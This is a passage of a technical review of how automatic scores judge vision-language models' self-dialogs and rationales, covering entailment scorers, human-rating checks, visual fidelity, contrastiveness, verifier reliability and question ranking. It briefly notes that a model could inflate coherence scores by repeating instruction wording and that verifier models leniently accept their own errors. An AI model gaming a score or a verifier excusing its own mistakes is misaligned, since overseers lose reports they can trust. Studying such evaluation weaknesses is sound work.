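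The adjusted version hides even more than the plain one. If the second answer had pushed the probability down to 0.04, its adjusted informativeness would be −0.76, and the maximum would again be 0.71. The dialog would get a good positive score despite ending with firm support for the wrong verdict. The summary is negative only if the evidence points to the wrong verdict after every answer that counts. In effect, it measures the dialog's strongest support for the right verdict, which is of limited use to an auditor trying to understand the final decision.

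An auditor can avoid this by also recording informativeness after the last answer, since that value already accounts for the earlier answers. If it is far below the maximum, that is a reason to read the dialog. This check requires no new computation because the method already produces a success probability for every turn.

This will not catch every contradiction, because the entailment model might leave the probability at 0.95 despite the second statement. The auditor can look for such cases by giving the model two statements at a time, one as the premise and the other as the hypothesis, and checking whether it labels any pair a contradiction. Comparing pairs is much closer to the task the model was trained on.

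### The check against human ratings

Storks and colleagues tested their measures on 50 turns from LLaVA's dialogs. They asked raters to imagine that they had just had eye surgery, could not see, and were asking a friend on a video call yes-no questions to find out whether they had succeeded at a familiar task. This is a good way to put people in the entailment model's position.

For relevance, the raters judged from 1 to 5 how helpful an answer to the next question could be, given the previous questions and answers. For informativeness, they judged how sure they were about whether they had succeeded. Five raters each rated 10 items per measure, for a total of 50 ratings per measure.

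The team compared the ratings with the automatic scores using Spearman's correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items. The correlation is 1 when the rankings match exactly and around 0 when they are unrelated. The intervals in the table are approximate 95% ranges for 50 independent ratings.

| Measure | Correlation with ratings | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
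| Relevance | 0.55 | 0.31 to 0.72 |
| Informativeness | 0.33 | 0.05 to 0.56 |
| Informativeness × relevance | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.69 |

The result for relevance is fairly encouraging. A correlation of 0.55 would be very unlikely if the score were unrelated to the ratings (p = 0.000037), and even the bottom of the range indicates some agreement. The result for informativeness is much weaker. The true correlation is probably above zero, but it could easily be too low for the score to help much with individual dialogs.

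Multiplying informativeness by relevance seems to help, and the team cites this as a reason for ranking questions by a product. But the ranges for 0.33 and 0.50 overlap heavily, and the team appears to have tried the product after seeing the weaker result, so the improvement could be partly luck. The check also supports the ranking formula only indirectly, because its product uses the answer LLaVA gave, while the formula uses the more informative of the two possible answers.

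The raters were co-authors other than the first author, and their peers. People who know how a score works may unintentionally rate in a similar way. Each item seems to have received only one rating, so we can't tell how closely two raters would have agreed. If they would often have disagreed, a correlation of 0.55 might be close to the best any automatic score could achieve. The team describes this as a pilot study that it did not scale up. Small checks are not unusual in this kind of work. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) used an entailment model to score 1,800 AI-written summaries of clinical trials and had a single annotator rate 51 outputs.

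Two design choices may have raised the correlations. The team inserts the instruction into the hypothesis word for word because rewriting it had lowered the correlation with human judgments. If they made that choice using the same 50 ratings, the reported figures are somewhat inflated. The 50 turns also came from two versions of LLaVA, one of which selected its questions by coherence score and had extra candidates modelled on human-written questions. If that version's questions were better overall, some of the correlation would reflect the difference between versions, whereas an auditor usually needs to know whether the score separates good questions from bad ones within a single system.

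The biggest gap is that the check did not test whether the entailment model correctly identifies if a dialog points to success or failure. Raters were asked to judge how sure they were, not whether they believed they had succeeded. Because informativeness is symmetric, an entailment model that was sure of success would agree perfectly with a rater who was equally sure of failure. Relevance has the same problem because it ignores which answer favours success. Reference-adjusted informativeness depends entirely on the direction of the model's judgment, and the team did not compare it, or the maximum over turns, with human ratings.

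### Where entailment models go wrong

Self-dialogs are quite different from the text in MultiNLI. Williams and colleagues took their premises from ten kinds of writing and speech, including telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides and fiction. They left out the image captions of an older collection, SNLI, even though these are probably closer to statements about what is visible in a kitchen. The premises are also single lines of text averaging 22 words, while a self-dialog can contain up to ten separate statements. No part of MultiNLI is designed to teach a model when a practical task counts as finished.

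People do not always agree about entailment either. When Williams and colleagues had other workers check part of MultiNLI, all five labels matched for only 58.2% of the pairs. For the pair "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy," the majority label was neutral, but one worker chose entailment. Borderline dialogs may therefore have no single correct success probability.

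#### Negation

A "No" answer normally becomes a statement containing "not", so the scores depend on how well the entailment model handles negation. In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) tested RoBERTa-large, which is roughly the same size as BART. After training on MultiNLI, it was right on 90.6% of ordinary pairs but only 69.9% of pairs to which researchers had added negation. For SNLI, the figures were 93.1% and 56.0%. Rezaei and Blanco's remedy, extra training on sentences with negation added or removed, helped on several other tests but did not raise the 69.9%. They did not test BART, so its error rate on self-dialogs is unknown.

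Such errors can arise when models learn to associate certain words with certain labels. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that in SNLI hypotheses, words like "not" and "never" correlate strongly with the contradiction label. A model may label "Nobody is sleeping" a contradiction because of the word "nobody", without using the premise.

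In a self-dialog the negation is in the premise, so this shortcut may not carry over fully. If it does, a model that treats "not" as a sign of failure would lower the success probability after "There are not any cherry tomatoes outside of the bowl", even though that statement suggests success. It might also lower the probability after "The bowl is not blue", which would make an irrelevant question look relevant.

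Training can reduce the problem. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the negation benchmark ScoNe-NLI, and the model scored between 97.5% and 100% on its six test sets. This shows that models of this size can learn to handle negation, at least in sentences similar to those they were trained on. It is less clear whether the skill would transfer to statements about kitchens.

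#### Shared words and missing evidence

Models trained on MultiNLI also tend to treat shared words as a sign of entailment, a known error that *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) discusses. For example, "The judge advised the scientist" and "The scientist advised the judge" contain the same words, but neither implies the other.

This is a particular risk for self-dialogs because the hypothesis quotes the instruction. "The cut cherry tomatoes are next to the bowl" shares most of its important words with "In a bowl, add the cut cherry tomatoes", but it describes an unfinished step. A VLM could raise its score by merely repeating the instruction's wording in its questions. Good questions could also raise the score because they have to name the same objects, so the score alone will not distinguish good questions from repetition.

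Entailment models can do fairly well even without the premise. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) trained a small model on SNLI using only the hypotheses. It reached 61.6% accuracy, compared with 89.4% with both sentences and 33.3% for guessing.

A bias caused by the hypothesis should largely cancel out in relevance, which compares two probabilities for the same hypothesis, but it does not cancel out in informativeness. If the model gives "The procedure 'Wash the lettuce' has been successfully executed" a probability of 0.90 whatever the premise, even a dialog about the colour of the bowl would have an informativeness of 0.53 bits.

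#### Evidence from related scores

Researchers have found similar weaknesses in automatic scores for whether a summary is faithful to its source. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) trained a simple classifier to predict human judgments from surface features such as word overlap, and used it to sort summaries by difficulty. Every metric performed best on the easy summaries, where surface features were enough to predict the human judgments, and even specialized metrics did poorly on the hard ones.

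Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, re-evaluated five leading metrics on 11 datasets and found them inconsistent with one another and biased against text that was heavily paraphrased or drew on distant parts of the source. This suggests that a VLM could lose points in a self-dialog for describing the right evidence in its own words. Because these findings concern a different task, they give a reason to test the entailment model on self-dialogs but don't show that it fails on them.

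### How to run a better check

An auditor can find many of these problems before recruiting raters. One quick test is to score every instruction with an irrelevant premise, such as "The bowl is blue." If an instruction's success probability is still far from 0.5, it will produce inflated informativeness scores. The auditor can set that instruction aside or report how much a dialog changes the probability from that starting point.

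Another way to test a scorer is to edit the statements and measure how much the scores change. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* compared how much metrics changed after factual corrections and after harmless edits. In a self-dialog, reordering the statements or replacing "The mug is not empty" with "The mug has something in it" should barely change the scores, while replacing "in the bowl" with "next to the bowl" should change them a lot. A few hundred such edits would show how much the scores depend on negation and shared words.

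The auditor should also try a different scorer. *Revisiting NLI* (2025) uses a newer entailment model, DeBERTa-v3-large, trained on about 885,000 pairs from 33 datasets, including MultiNLI and others with examples written to fool earlier models. A current large language model could also estimate the success probability, and would probably handle negation better than BART. It should not be the model under audit, and it should receive only the text, or its score would measure something else.

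The choice of scorer can change the conclusions. *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (2025) found that entailment models and large language models ranked systems that explain product recommendations differently, and that the language models' scores were more stable. Part of the reason was that the entailment models compared single statements, while the language models received the full explanation. BART receives the whole self-dialog, so the gap between scorers might be smaller here. Still, if two reasonable scorers rank the VLMs' coherence differently, the auditor should not report a ranking.

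Human ratings are still necessary because two automatic scorers can share faults. An auditor needs roughly 300 items to estimate a correlation of about 0.33 to within 0.1. At least three people should rate each item so the auditor can measure their agreement. The raters should have no connection with the project and should not know the automatic scores or which system wrote the dialog.

It would also be better to ask raters how likely it is that the person has succeeded, from 0% to 100%, instead of how sure they are. The auditor could then compare their answers with the entailment model's success probability and find any dialogs where the model treats evidence of success as evidence of failure, or the reverse. The auditor could still calculate informativeness from the raters' percentages, using the same formula.

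The sample should include plenty of "No" answers, contradictions and late turns from every VLM in the audit, and the auditor should report results separately for each group. The overall correlation could be fairly high even if the score fails on every dialog that contains a "not". If the auditor plans to report one score per dialog, raters should also judge some complete dialogs, because agreement on single turns does not show that the maximum over turns is a valid score for the whole dialog.

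Godbole and Jia urge users to validate such metrics by hand in their own domain, and this applies when the task changes as well as when the model does. Good agreement on recipe steps would be weak evidence that a metric works for bicycle repair, where the entailment model would have to recognize a description of a correctly fitted chain.

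## Checking the rationale against the image and the other possible answers

Visual fidelity uses the image, unlike the coherence scores. *Believing without Seeing* defines it as the share of a rationale's claims about the image that a separate check confirms. The paper also proposes contrastiveness, which measures how strongly the rationale supports the chosen answer compared with all the possible answers.

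### How the two scores work

Visual fidelity takes three steps:

1. A language model receives the question, the VLM's answer and the rationale. It writes yes-no questions about the visual details in the rationale, phrased so that "yes" confirms the detail.
2. A VLM acting as verifier receives the image and one question at a time, and answers "yes" or "no".
3. The score is the number of "yes" answers divided by the number of questions.

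The team used GPT-4o for both roles. Its prompt includes an example rationale that someone is wearing a helmet because they are cycling on a busy street. A good question for this rationale is "Is the street in the image busy with traffic?", while a bad one is whether the cyclist is worried about head injuries, because a photograph cannot show that worry. Visual fidelity therefore covers the rationale's description of the image, but not the reasoning from that description to the answer.

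Contrastiveness takes four steps:

1. A language model masks every mention of a possible answer in the rationale, so that the entailment model cannot simply match words.
2. It combines the question with each possible answer to make a statement, such as "The photo reflects noon."
3. An entailment model estimates the probability that the masked rationale implies each statement.
4. The score is the probability for the chosen answer divided by the sum of the probabilities for all the answers.

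In the paper's main example, the VLM has to choose whether a photograph reflects morning, noon, afternoon or dawn. The right answer is afternoon, but the VLM answers noon. According to its explanation, there is a clock on the side of a building, and the light and shadows show that the sun is at its peak. Half of the visual claims fail the check, including the one about the shadows, so visual fidelity is 0.50.

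The entailment model gives noon 0.98, afternoon 0.72 and morning 0.01, and dawn adds almost nothing. Contrastiveness is therefore

0.98 / (0.98 + 0.72 + 0.01) ≈ 0.57

The explanation mentions the clock but not the time it shows, which would have settled the question. The rest of the explanation fits "afternoon" nearly as well as "noon". The product of the two scores is about 0.29, a clear warning. On three text-only scores, the same explanation got 0.98, 1.00 and 0.88.

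Contrastiveness does not use the image either. If the VLM had falsely added that the clock's hands pointed to twelve, the rationale would have supported "afternoon" less, and contrastiveness would probably have gone up. Only visual fidelity could have detected the false detail.

Contrastiveness is also a ratio, so it can be high even when support for the answer is weak. For a photograph of cupcakes, LLaVA correctly identified the white topping as icing. When the team masked that answer in the explanation, the entailment model gave it a probability of only 0.39, yet contrastiveness was 0.996 because butter, mayo and ice cream had almost no support. A low score can come from overlap between the options. When LLaVA wrongly described a crowded surface as "empty", contrastiveness was 0.39, but two of the other options were "barren" and "minimalist", which any explanation supporting "empty" would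 also partly support.

### Applying them to a self-dialog

A self-dialog already contains questions, so the auditor doesn't need to write new ones. The auditor can give these questions and the photograph to a second VLM and count how often its answers match those in the dialog. Matches on both "Yes" and "No" have to count. This check can catch a wrong answer without the true label.

Procedural mistake detection has only two possible answers, success and mistake. Contrastiveness is therefore close to the success probability p when the VLM decides "success", and to 1 − p when it decides "mistake". Unlike informativeness, it depends on the VLM's own decision. If the success probability is 0.04 and the VLM decides "success", contrastiveness would be about 0.04, while informativeness would still be high. Contrastiveness is thus a simple test of answer–rationale agreement, meaning whether the rationale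 supports the stated decision.

### Scores for right and wrong answers

The team tested LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-4o on 500 questions from each of three tasks. A-OKVQA has multiple-choice questions that need general knowledge as well as the image. MMMU-Pro has harder multiple-choice questions from many academic disciplines. VizWiz has questions that blind and low-vision people asked about photographs they took.

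For comparison, the team included three text-only scores:

- Simulatability is the probability that the rationale, with the chosen answer masked, entails that answer.
- Informativeness is 1 if GPT-4o finds anything in the rationale that goes beyond restating the answer, and 0 otherwise.
- Commonsense plausibility is a separate model's estimate of how well the rationale fits everyday knowledge.

The gap in the table is the mean score for right answers minus the mean score for wrong ones. Calibration error treats the score as a probability and measures how far, on average, it is from the actual share of right answers. If the scores were perfectly calibrated, rationales scoring around 0.8 would accompany right answers about 80% of the time. Both columns are averages over the three models and three tasks.

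| Score | Gap | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness (text-only) | 0.004 | 0.357 |
| Commonsense plausibility | 0.011 | 0.275 |
| Simulatability | 0.100 | 0.347 |
| Visual fidelity | 0.106 | 0.279 |
| Contrastiveness | 0.119 | 0.254 |
| Average of visual fidelity and contrastiveness | 0.112 | 0.197 |
| Product of visual fidelity and contrastiveness | 0.161 | 0.234 |

The product of the two scores has the widest gap, which suggests that they catch different problems. People in the same paper's user study also judged answers more accurately when they saw this product. But the advantage over text-only scoring is smaller than one might expect from the paper's argument. Simulatability, which doesn't use the image, does nearly as well as visual fidelity, and on MMMU-Pro its gap (0.111) is slightly wider than that of visual fidelity (0.099) or contrastiveness (0.101) alone.

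The gap is also an imperfect measure because it depends on how widely a score's values are spread. Halving every value would halve the gap without changing how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Commonsense plausibility may therefore look worse than it is.

A fairly low calibration error can also mislead. Qwen2.5-VL was right on 84.8% of the A-OKVQA questions, and informativeness had a calibration error of 0.152. Giving every rationale a score of 1 would produce the same error (1 − 0.848 = 0.152) but would not help find the wrong answers. The average of the two new scores is better calibrated overall than their product, but on MMMU-Pro the product has a much lower calibration error (0.182 against 0.343). The product of two numbers below 1 is smaller than either number, which suits a task where models are often wrong. An auditor who wants to read the average or the product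 as a probability should first adjust it on labelled examples from the same task.

#### A different "informativeness"

Informativeness fails in this table, but that is weak evidence about the entropy-based informativeness of Storks and colleagues, because the version here only checks whether the rationale adds new information. "The bowl is blue" would score 1 because it is new, while its entropy-based score should be near zero.

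Simulatability is a more similar measure, since it also applies an entailment model to the text alone. Its gap of 0.100 is mildly encouraging for self-dialogs, but the gap varied a lot, from 0.247 for Qwen2.5-VL on A-OKVQA to −0.130 for GPT-4o on VizWiz.

#### Comparison with token probabilities

For LLaVA, the team could also use the probability the model gave to the first token (a word or part of a word) of its answer. This takes almost no effort to record.

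| Task | Score | Gap | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | Token probability | 0.252 | 0.046 |
| A-OKVQA | Product | 0.320 | 0.164 |
| MMMU-Pro | Token probability | 0.055 | 0.356 |
| MMMU-Pro | Product | 0.090 | 0.144 |

On the easier task, the token probability was much better calibrated than the product, but its gap was narrower. On the harder task, the token probability did poorly on both measures, and its gap was not statistically significant. Asking LLaVA whether its own answer was correct worked badly on both tasks, with gaps of 0.032 and −0.001.

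This comparison covers only one model, and an old one. It also favors the product, because GPT-4o, which does the checking, is a stronger model than LLaVA. Some of the benefit may come from having a better model examine the image. A useful baseline would be to ask GPT-4o the original question and see whether its answer matches LLaVA's. If that predicted accuracy equally well, the rationale would have added nothing to the prediction, though it could still help locate an error.

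### The poor results on VizWiz

On VizWiz, contrastiveness had an average gap of −0.001. For GPT-4o, contrastiveness and the product both averaged higher for answers marked wrong than for those marked right, with gaps of −0.097 and −0.082.

The team mainly blames the labels when an answer with high visual fidelity is marked wrong. In one case, GPT-4o identified a cityscape as downtown Toronto, citing a bank's logo on a tower, but the accepted answers were phrases like "tall buildings". An expert reviewed 20 GPT-4o answers that had been marked wrong despite a visual fidelity above 0.9 and judged 12 of them valid, compared with 5 out of 20 for Qwen2.5-VL and 3 out of 20 for LLaVA.

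This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Random labelling errors would shrink the gap towards zero without reversing it. For the gap to reverse, the valid answers marked wrong must score higher than the answers marked right, perhaps because GPT-4o gives unusually detailed explanations for its more specific answers. By the official labels, GPT-4o was right on 84% of the 500 questions, so only about 80 answers need relabelling. Recomputing the gap with the new labels would largely show whether the explanation is correct. The labels in Ego4D-PMD could have the same problem.

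One of the team's examples may show an error by the verifier. Qwen2.5-VL answered "keyboard" for a blurry photograph, and its explanation described a synthesizer with piano-like keys. The accepted answers included "laptop" and "computer monitor", so the keys may well have belonged to a computer. The explanation still had a visual fidelity of 1.000.

VizWiz also has no fixed list of answers, so measuring contrastiveness required invented alternatives. GPT-4o wrote three wrong answers for each question, with the correct answers in its prompt. An auditor of a deployed system would not have those correct answers. The alternatives can also be too unlike the model's answer to expose its mistake. LLaVA said that a bottle of bacon bits contained "spices", and the alternatives were a pen, a laser pointer and a small torch. A rationale could rule out all three without giving any reason to prefer spices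 to bacon bits.

The team tested the invented alternatives by using them on A-OKVQA in place of the original options. The contrastiveness gap fell by roughly half for all three models (from 0.248 to 0.111 for GPT-4o), which the team attributes to harder alternatives. But some of the alternatives were not really wrong, such as "buttercream" when the correct answer was "frosting", or "living room" when it was "room". Good evidence for frosting will often be good evidence for buttercream, so the score penalizes sound rationales. Procedural mistake detection avoids this problem because its two verdicts are mutually exclusive.

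### How reliable is the verifier?

The visual fidelity score depends on how well a VLM checks claims, and VLMs themselves make the errors that the score is meant to catch. Three experts reviewed 210 questions that GPT-4o wrote for 100 explanations. They judged 95.2% of the questions to be properly based on the explanation and image, and 95.0% of the verifier's answers to be correct.

These figures are good, but each explanation had only about two questions, so one wrong answer typically changes the score by half. If errors are independent and 5% of answers are wrong, about one in ten two-question scores contains an error. The overall rate may also hide poor performance on false claims. If 90% of the claims were true, a verifier that always answered "yes" would be right 90% of the time but miss every false claim. An auditor therefore needs a separate error rate for false claims.

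Two experts also rated 100 examples. On visual fidelity, they agreed fairly well with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.68) and moderately with the automatic score (0.51 and 0.49). The difference is partly due to the cut-off. The experts gave a 1 only if every visual detail was right, while the team counted an automatic score of at least 0.5 as a 1. The noon explanation, with half its claims false, would pass the automatic check but fail with the experts. On contrastiveness, the experts agreed less with each other (0.46), so their agreement with the automatic score (0.44 and 0.39) is about as high as one could expect.

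The team also replaced GPT-4o with two smaller verifiers. The next table gives the gap in visual fidelity, averaged over A-OKVQA and VizWiz.

| Rationales written by | GPT-4o as verifier | Gemma-3n as verifier | Qwen2.5-VL as verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

The paper concludes that visual fidelity is stable across verifiers, which seems generous, since the overall average is 0.154 with Qwen2.5-VL and only 0.061 with Gemma-3n. Two models in the table also checked their own rationales. GPT-4o did worse than Qwen2.5-VL on GPT-4o's rationales, but Qwen2.5-VL did better than the other verifiers on its own rationales, so the table shows no clear penalty for self-checking. The gap is an imprecise measure of such a penalty, because it does not show which false claims a verifier accepted.

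### Shared blind spots

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The team had six open VLMs check answers to questions about medical images. When the models checked their own answers, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones. The team then gave every model the wrong answers of all six, without naming the source. Even after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were, the team found that all six were more likely to accept their own errors, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high as for the other models' errors. For a model that accepted half of the others' errors, these odds would mean accepting about 70% to 90% of its own.

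Hiding the answer does not solve this. When the models answered the question again without seeing their first answer, they made the same error or a compatible one 79.0% of the time. A model that mistakes a shadow for a tomato will probably do so again in a fresh conversation. These were small models on a specialized task, and the same team found that false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general images. The models were also judging whole answers, whereas visual fidelity is checked one claim at a time. The rates may therefore be much lower for kitchen photographs, but models will probably still tend to repeat their own mistakes.

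Using a different verifier is likely to be only a partial remedy when the task involves images. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that, in text-only tasks, language models are biased towards accepting wrong solutions from themselves and their own model family, and that a verifier whose solutions are meaningfully different reduces this bias. With images, however, different models may share the same weakness. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of each image that a question was about and measured how much the model's output changed. For six VLMs on three benchmarks, the output barely changed on 40% to 97% of the questions. The models also tended to be insensitive on the same questions, with an average rank correlation between two models of 0.51 within a family and 0.37 across families.

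An insensitive model may still be right, since it can often guess a hidden object from its surroundings. But Zhang found examples that three models all answered wrongly with over 99% confidence. Agreement between two VLMs is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources, and an auditor should not simply multiply the VLMs' error rates to estimate how often both are wrong.

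A verifier's ability may matter as much as its model family. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) split VLMs' reasoning into steps that describe the image and steps that draw inferences, and had a judge model check only the descriptions. They call what this measures visual faithfulness, which this report treats as a form of visual fidelity. In one test, 8.4% of the descriptive steps by ThinkLite-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, did not match the image. They then had a checker flag such steps so that the model could rewrite them.

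| Checker | Descriptive steps that do not match the image |
|---|---|
| None | 8.4% |
| ThinkLite-VL itself | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7% |

Claude 4 Sonnet did the final scoring, so it may have favoured corrections prompted by a model from its own family. The Qwen result does not have this problem. ThinkLite-VL is built on a smaller Qwen2.5-VL model, so a larger model from the same family evidently caught most of the errors that ThinkLite-VL did not detect in its own output. *When to Rethink* (2026) similarly found that verification improved VLMs' answers across models and benchmarks, and that stronger judges improved them more.

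Uppaal and colleagues compared judges with human ratings of 300 examples. Even the best judge reached an agreement of only 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the weakest reached 0.45.

### Making the check harder to fool

The verifier should not receive the rationale. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) inserted a false statement about an image, such as the wrong colour for a bathroom's walls, at the start of ten VLMs' reasoning. The questions were about everyday scenes, and the models could answer them correctly without the insertion. With it, the models recovered and gave the right answer only 50% of the time, compared with 94% after a sentence with no factual content. When a written description replaced the image, with the false statement still inserted, they recovered 86% of the time. Placing the false statement in the user's prompt instead helped some models and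 hurt others, so it is hard to predict how receiving a rationale would affect a verifier. Visual fidelity largely avoids this problem because it sends the verifier one short question at a time.

Asking a VLM for an overall judgment is riskier. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, had VLMs choose the better of two answers about an image. Removing the image lowered their accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. The VLMs tended to choose the more detailed answer even when it was wrong, such as one that included a made-up name for a park. Zou and colleagues call this level of detail "informativeness", which differs from the earlier uses of the word.

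For free-text rationales, *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) found that splitting the text into claims works better one sentence at a time than on the whole response at once. It also helps to rewrite each sentence so that it makes sense by itself. For example, "It is empty" can be checked only after "it" is replaced with "the bowl".

The wording of the questions also affects the score. In visual fidelity, "yes" always confirms the rationale, so a verifier that tends to answer "yes" will inflate the score. Jin and colleagues tested a method that avoids such leading questions. The model produces a rival answer and turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question. For the recipe step, this might be "Where are the cherry tomatoes?" instead of "Are there cherry tomatoes in the bowl?" A fresh copy of the model, which is given the image but neither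 answer, responds to the question, and the method keeps the original answer only if the response supports it. The method cut the share of wrong answers accepted to about 40%. It also rejected more right answers, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers) was only 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Another option is to use a committee of judges. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) used five VLM judges from four model families to mark false passages in VLMs' responses, and trained the judges on different examples to make their errors less alike.

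Planted errors are a good way to test any verifier. The auditor can take claims that people have confirmed, change one detail in each, and count how many of the false versions the verifier accepts. Some changes should be obvious and others subtle, because people miss subtle ones too. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026), everyone rejected a claim that a boy in a picture had a toy gun, but only 40% rejected one that his pacifier was a blue candy. Human reviewers who set the standard for a verifier therefore need time and a clear view of the image.

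### True claims that do not support the answer

A rationale can pass every visual check and still be a bad argument. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked VLMs whether images would persuade people of a message. One model rated a picture persuasive for "Make coffee at home" because it showed a coffee machine. The picture did show one, but people did not find it persuasive. In the kitchen example, "there are tomatoes in the bowl" is likewise true but weak evidence. Contrastiveness can expose this weakness if the entailment model classifies the statement as also compatible with an unfinished step.

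Lee and colleagues score three properties of a rationale separately: whether the image supports its claims, whether the decision matches it, and whether the decision changes when the cited evidence changes. Training on varied rationales improved the first two but involved a trade-off with the third. A VLM can therefore learn to describe an image more accurately without its decisions depending more on what it describes. Checking the rationale against the image cannot reveal this, so *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) edits the image itself.

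## Comparing coherence scores with decision accuracy

An auditor without true labels can use coherence scores to tell which decisions are likely to be right only if coherence correlates with accuracy. Storks and colleagues tested this by raising the coherence of three open models' dialogs and measuring whether accuracy rose too. They raised coherence by choosing higher-scoring questions and, for LLaVA, also by training the model to write them.

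### Choosing questions by coherence

In the standard self-dialog, the system asks the candidate question to which the model assigns the highest probability. The team made two changes, separately and together. They ranked candidates by relevance times potential informativeness rather than by probability, and they doubled the pool from four to eight. To write the extra four, the model received the 60 human-written questions as examples, the current instruction, and its own last two questions.

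Each cell in the table gives accuracy, followed by mean relevance in brackets. Relevance is a percentage here, so 0.40 appears as 40%.

| Model | Standard | Examples only | Coherence ranking only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 63.5% (17.5%) | 65.2% (13.9%) | 64.6% (25.5%) | 66.6% (35.2%) |
| LLaVA | 60.7% (40.3%) | 61.8% (36.5%) | 61.4% (66.5%) | 67.8% (75.5%) |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 61.0% (16.5%) | 59.1% (15.9%) | 60.2% (25.2%) | 61.7% (52.5%) |

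With both changes, LLaVA gained 7.1 points of accuracy and InstructBLIP gained 3.1. Llama 3.2 Vision gained only 0.7, although its relevance more than tripled.

Some of these differences could be due to chance. An accuracy of p measured on n examples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 1.1 percentage points for p = 0.65 and n = 2,000. The standard error of the difference between two such accuracies is about 1.5 points, so differences of less than 3 points could easily be noise. All versions used the same test examples, which probably makes the comparisons somewhat more precise than this. LLaVA's gain is well above 3 points, InstructBLIP's is borderline, and Llama's is indistinguishable from zero.

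The gains were different on the 500 validation examples, where LLaVA gained 2.4 points, InstructBLIP 2.2 and Llama 4.0. With so few examples, each gain has a standard error of about 3 points, so these results don't contradict the test results. But an auditor who had only the validation examples might have concluded that Llama benefited most.

The middle columns of the table cast doubt on the idea that relevance caused the accuracy gains. Coherence ranking alone raised LLaVA's relevance by 26 points but its accuracy by only 0.7. Adding only the examples raised InstructBLIP's accuracy by 1.7 points while its relevance fell. LLaVA's large accuracy gain appeared only when the team made both changes.

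This may be because LLaVA rarely assigns the highest probability to the example-based questions. On the validation data, they made up 9.0% of the questions it asked under standard ranking and 30.6% under coherence ranking. Perhaps these questions, which are modelled on human ones, improved the decisions, and coherence ranking helped mainly by selecting them more often. If so, this doesn't hold for every model, since Llama's share of example-based questions rose from 5.2% to 36.5% with no clear gain in test accuracy.

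### A control that ignores coherence

Storks and colleagues also ran a control that ranked candidate questions by diversity. A small language model converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system asks the candidate question that is furthest, on average, from the questions already in the dialog. This ranking doesn't use the entailment model, and a question can rank highly even if it has nothing to do with the task.

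The next table compares the two rankings, with the example-based candidates included in both. Relevance is again in brackets.

| Model | Ranked by diversity | Ranked by coherence | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 64.7% (15.1%) | 66.6% (35.2%) | 1.9 |
| LLaVA | 67.1% (39.8%) | 67.8% (75.5%) | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 59.6% (22.6%) | 61.7% (52.5%) | 2.1 |

LLaVA reached almost the same accuracy with diverse questions, although they were no more relevant than those in the standard version. On the validation examples, the diversity version scored slightly higher (65.2% against 64.4%). Most of LLaVA's gain therefore does not depend on higher relevance.

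Coherence ranking came out ahead for all three models with the example-based candidates included, but without them the differences were 0.4, −1.5 and −0.7 points. It could still have a small advantage, but its average lead over all six comparisons is about half a point, which is less than the standard error of that average.

Storks and colleagues acknowledge that diversity may account for some of the improvement. They add that coherence ranking produced more relevant and informative dialogs and usually needed fewer questions. For LLaVA, it averaged 3.46 questions, compared with 4.32 under diversity ranking. These advantages give developers a good reason to prefer coherence ranking. It matters more to an auditor that dialogs with 40% relevance and dialogs with 76% relevance led to about equally accurate decisions.

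As a further control, the team could choose at random among the eight candidates or always choose an example-based one. If LLaVA still reached about 67%, the gain would come from the extra candidates, and neither ranking would matter much.

### Training a model to ask coherent questions

The team also fine-tuned LLaVA to write coherent questions, using a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). It trains a model on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. For a preferred question Q⁺ and a rejected question Q⁻, training minimizes

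Loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(Q⁺) / π₀(Q⁺)) − log(π(Q⁻) / π₀(Q⁻)) ] )

Here π is the probability the model assigns to a question during training, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before training. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls when the ratio π/π₀ increases more for the preferred question than for the rejected one.

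The team used the coherence ranking to build preference pairs for DPO, instead of the human judgments that many uses of DPO rely on. They ran LLaVA on 10,000 training examples and took pairs of candidate questions from the dialogs. In each pair, the preferred question was the top-ranked candidate and the rejected one came from the bottom half. They left out turns in which LLaVA had answered the top question with "Unsure".

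The trained weights were active only when LLaVA wrote questions, and the original LLaVA still answered them and made the decision. Changes in accuracy should therefore come from the questions, or from the decision threshold and stopping settings, which the team retuned for each version.

| Version of LLaVA | Accuracy | Relevance | Adjusted informativeness | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
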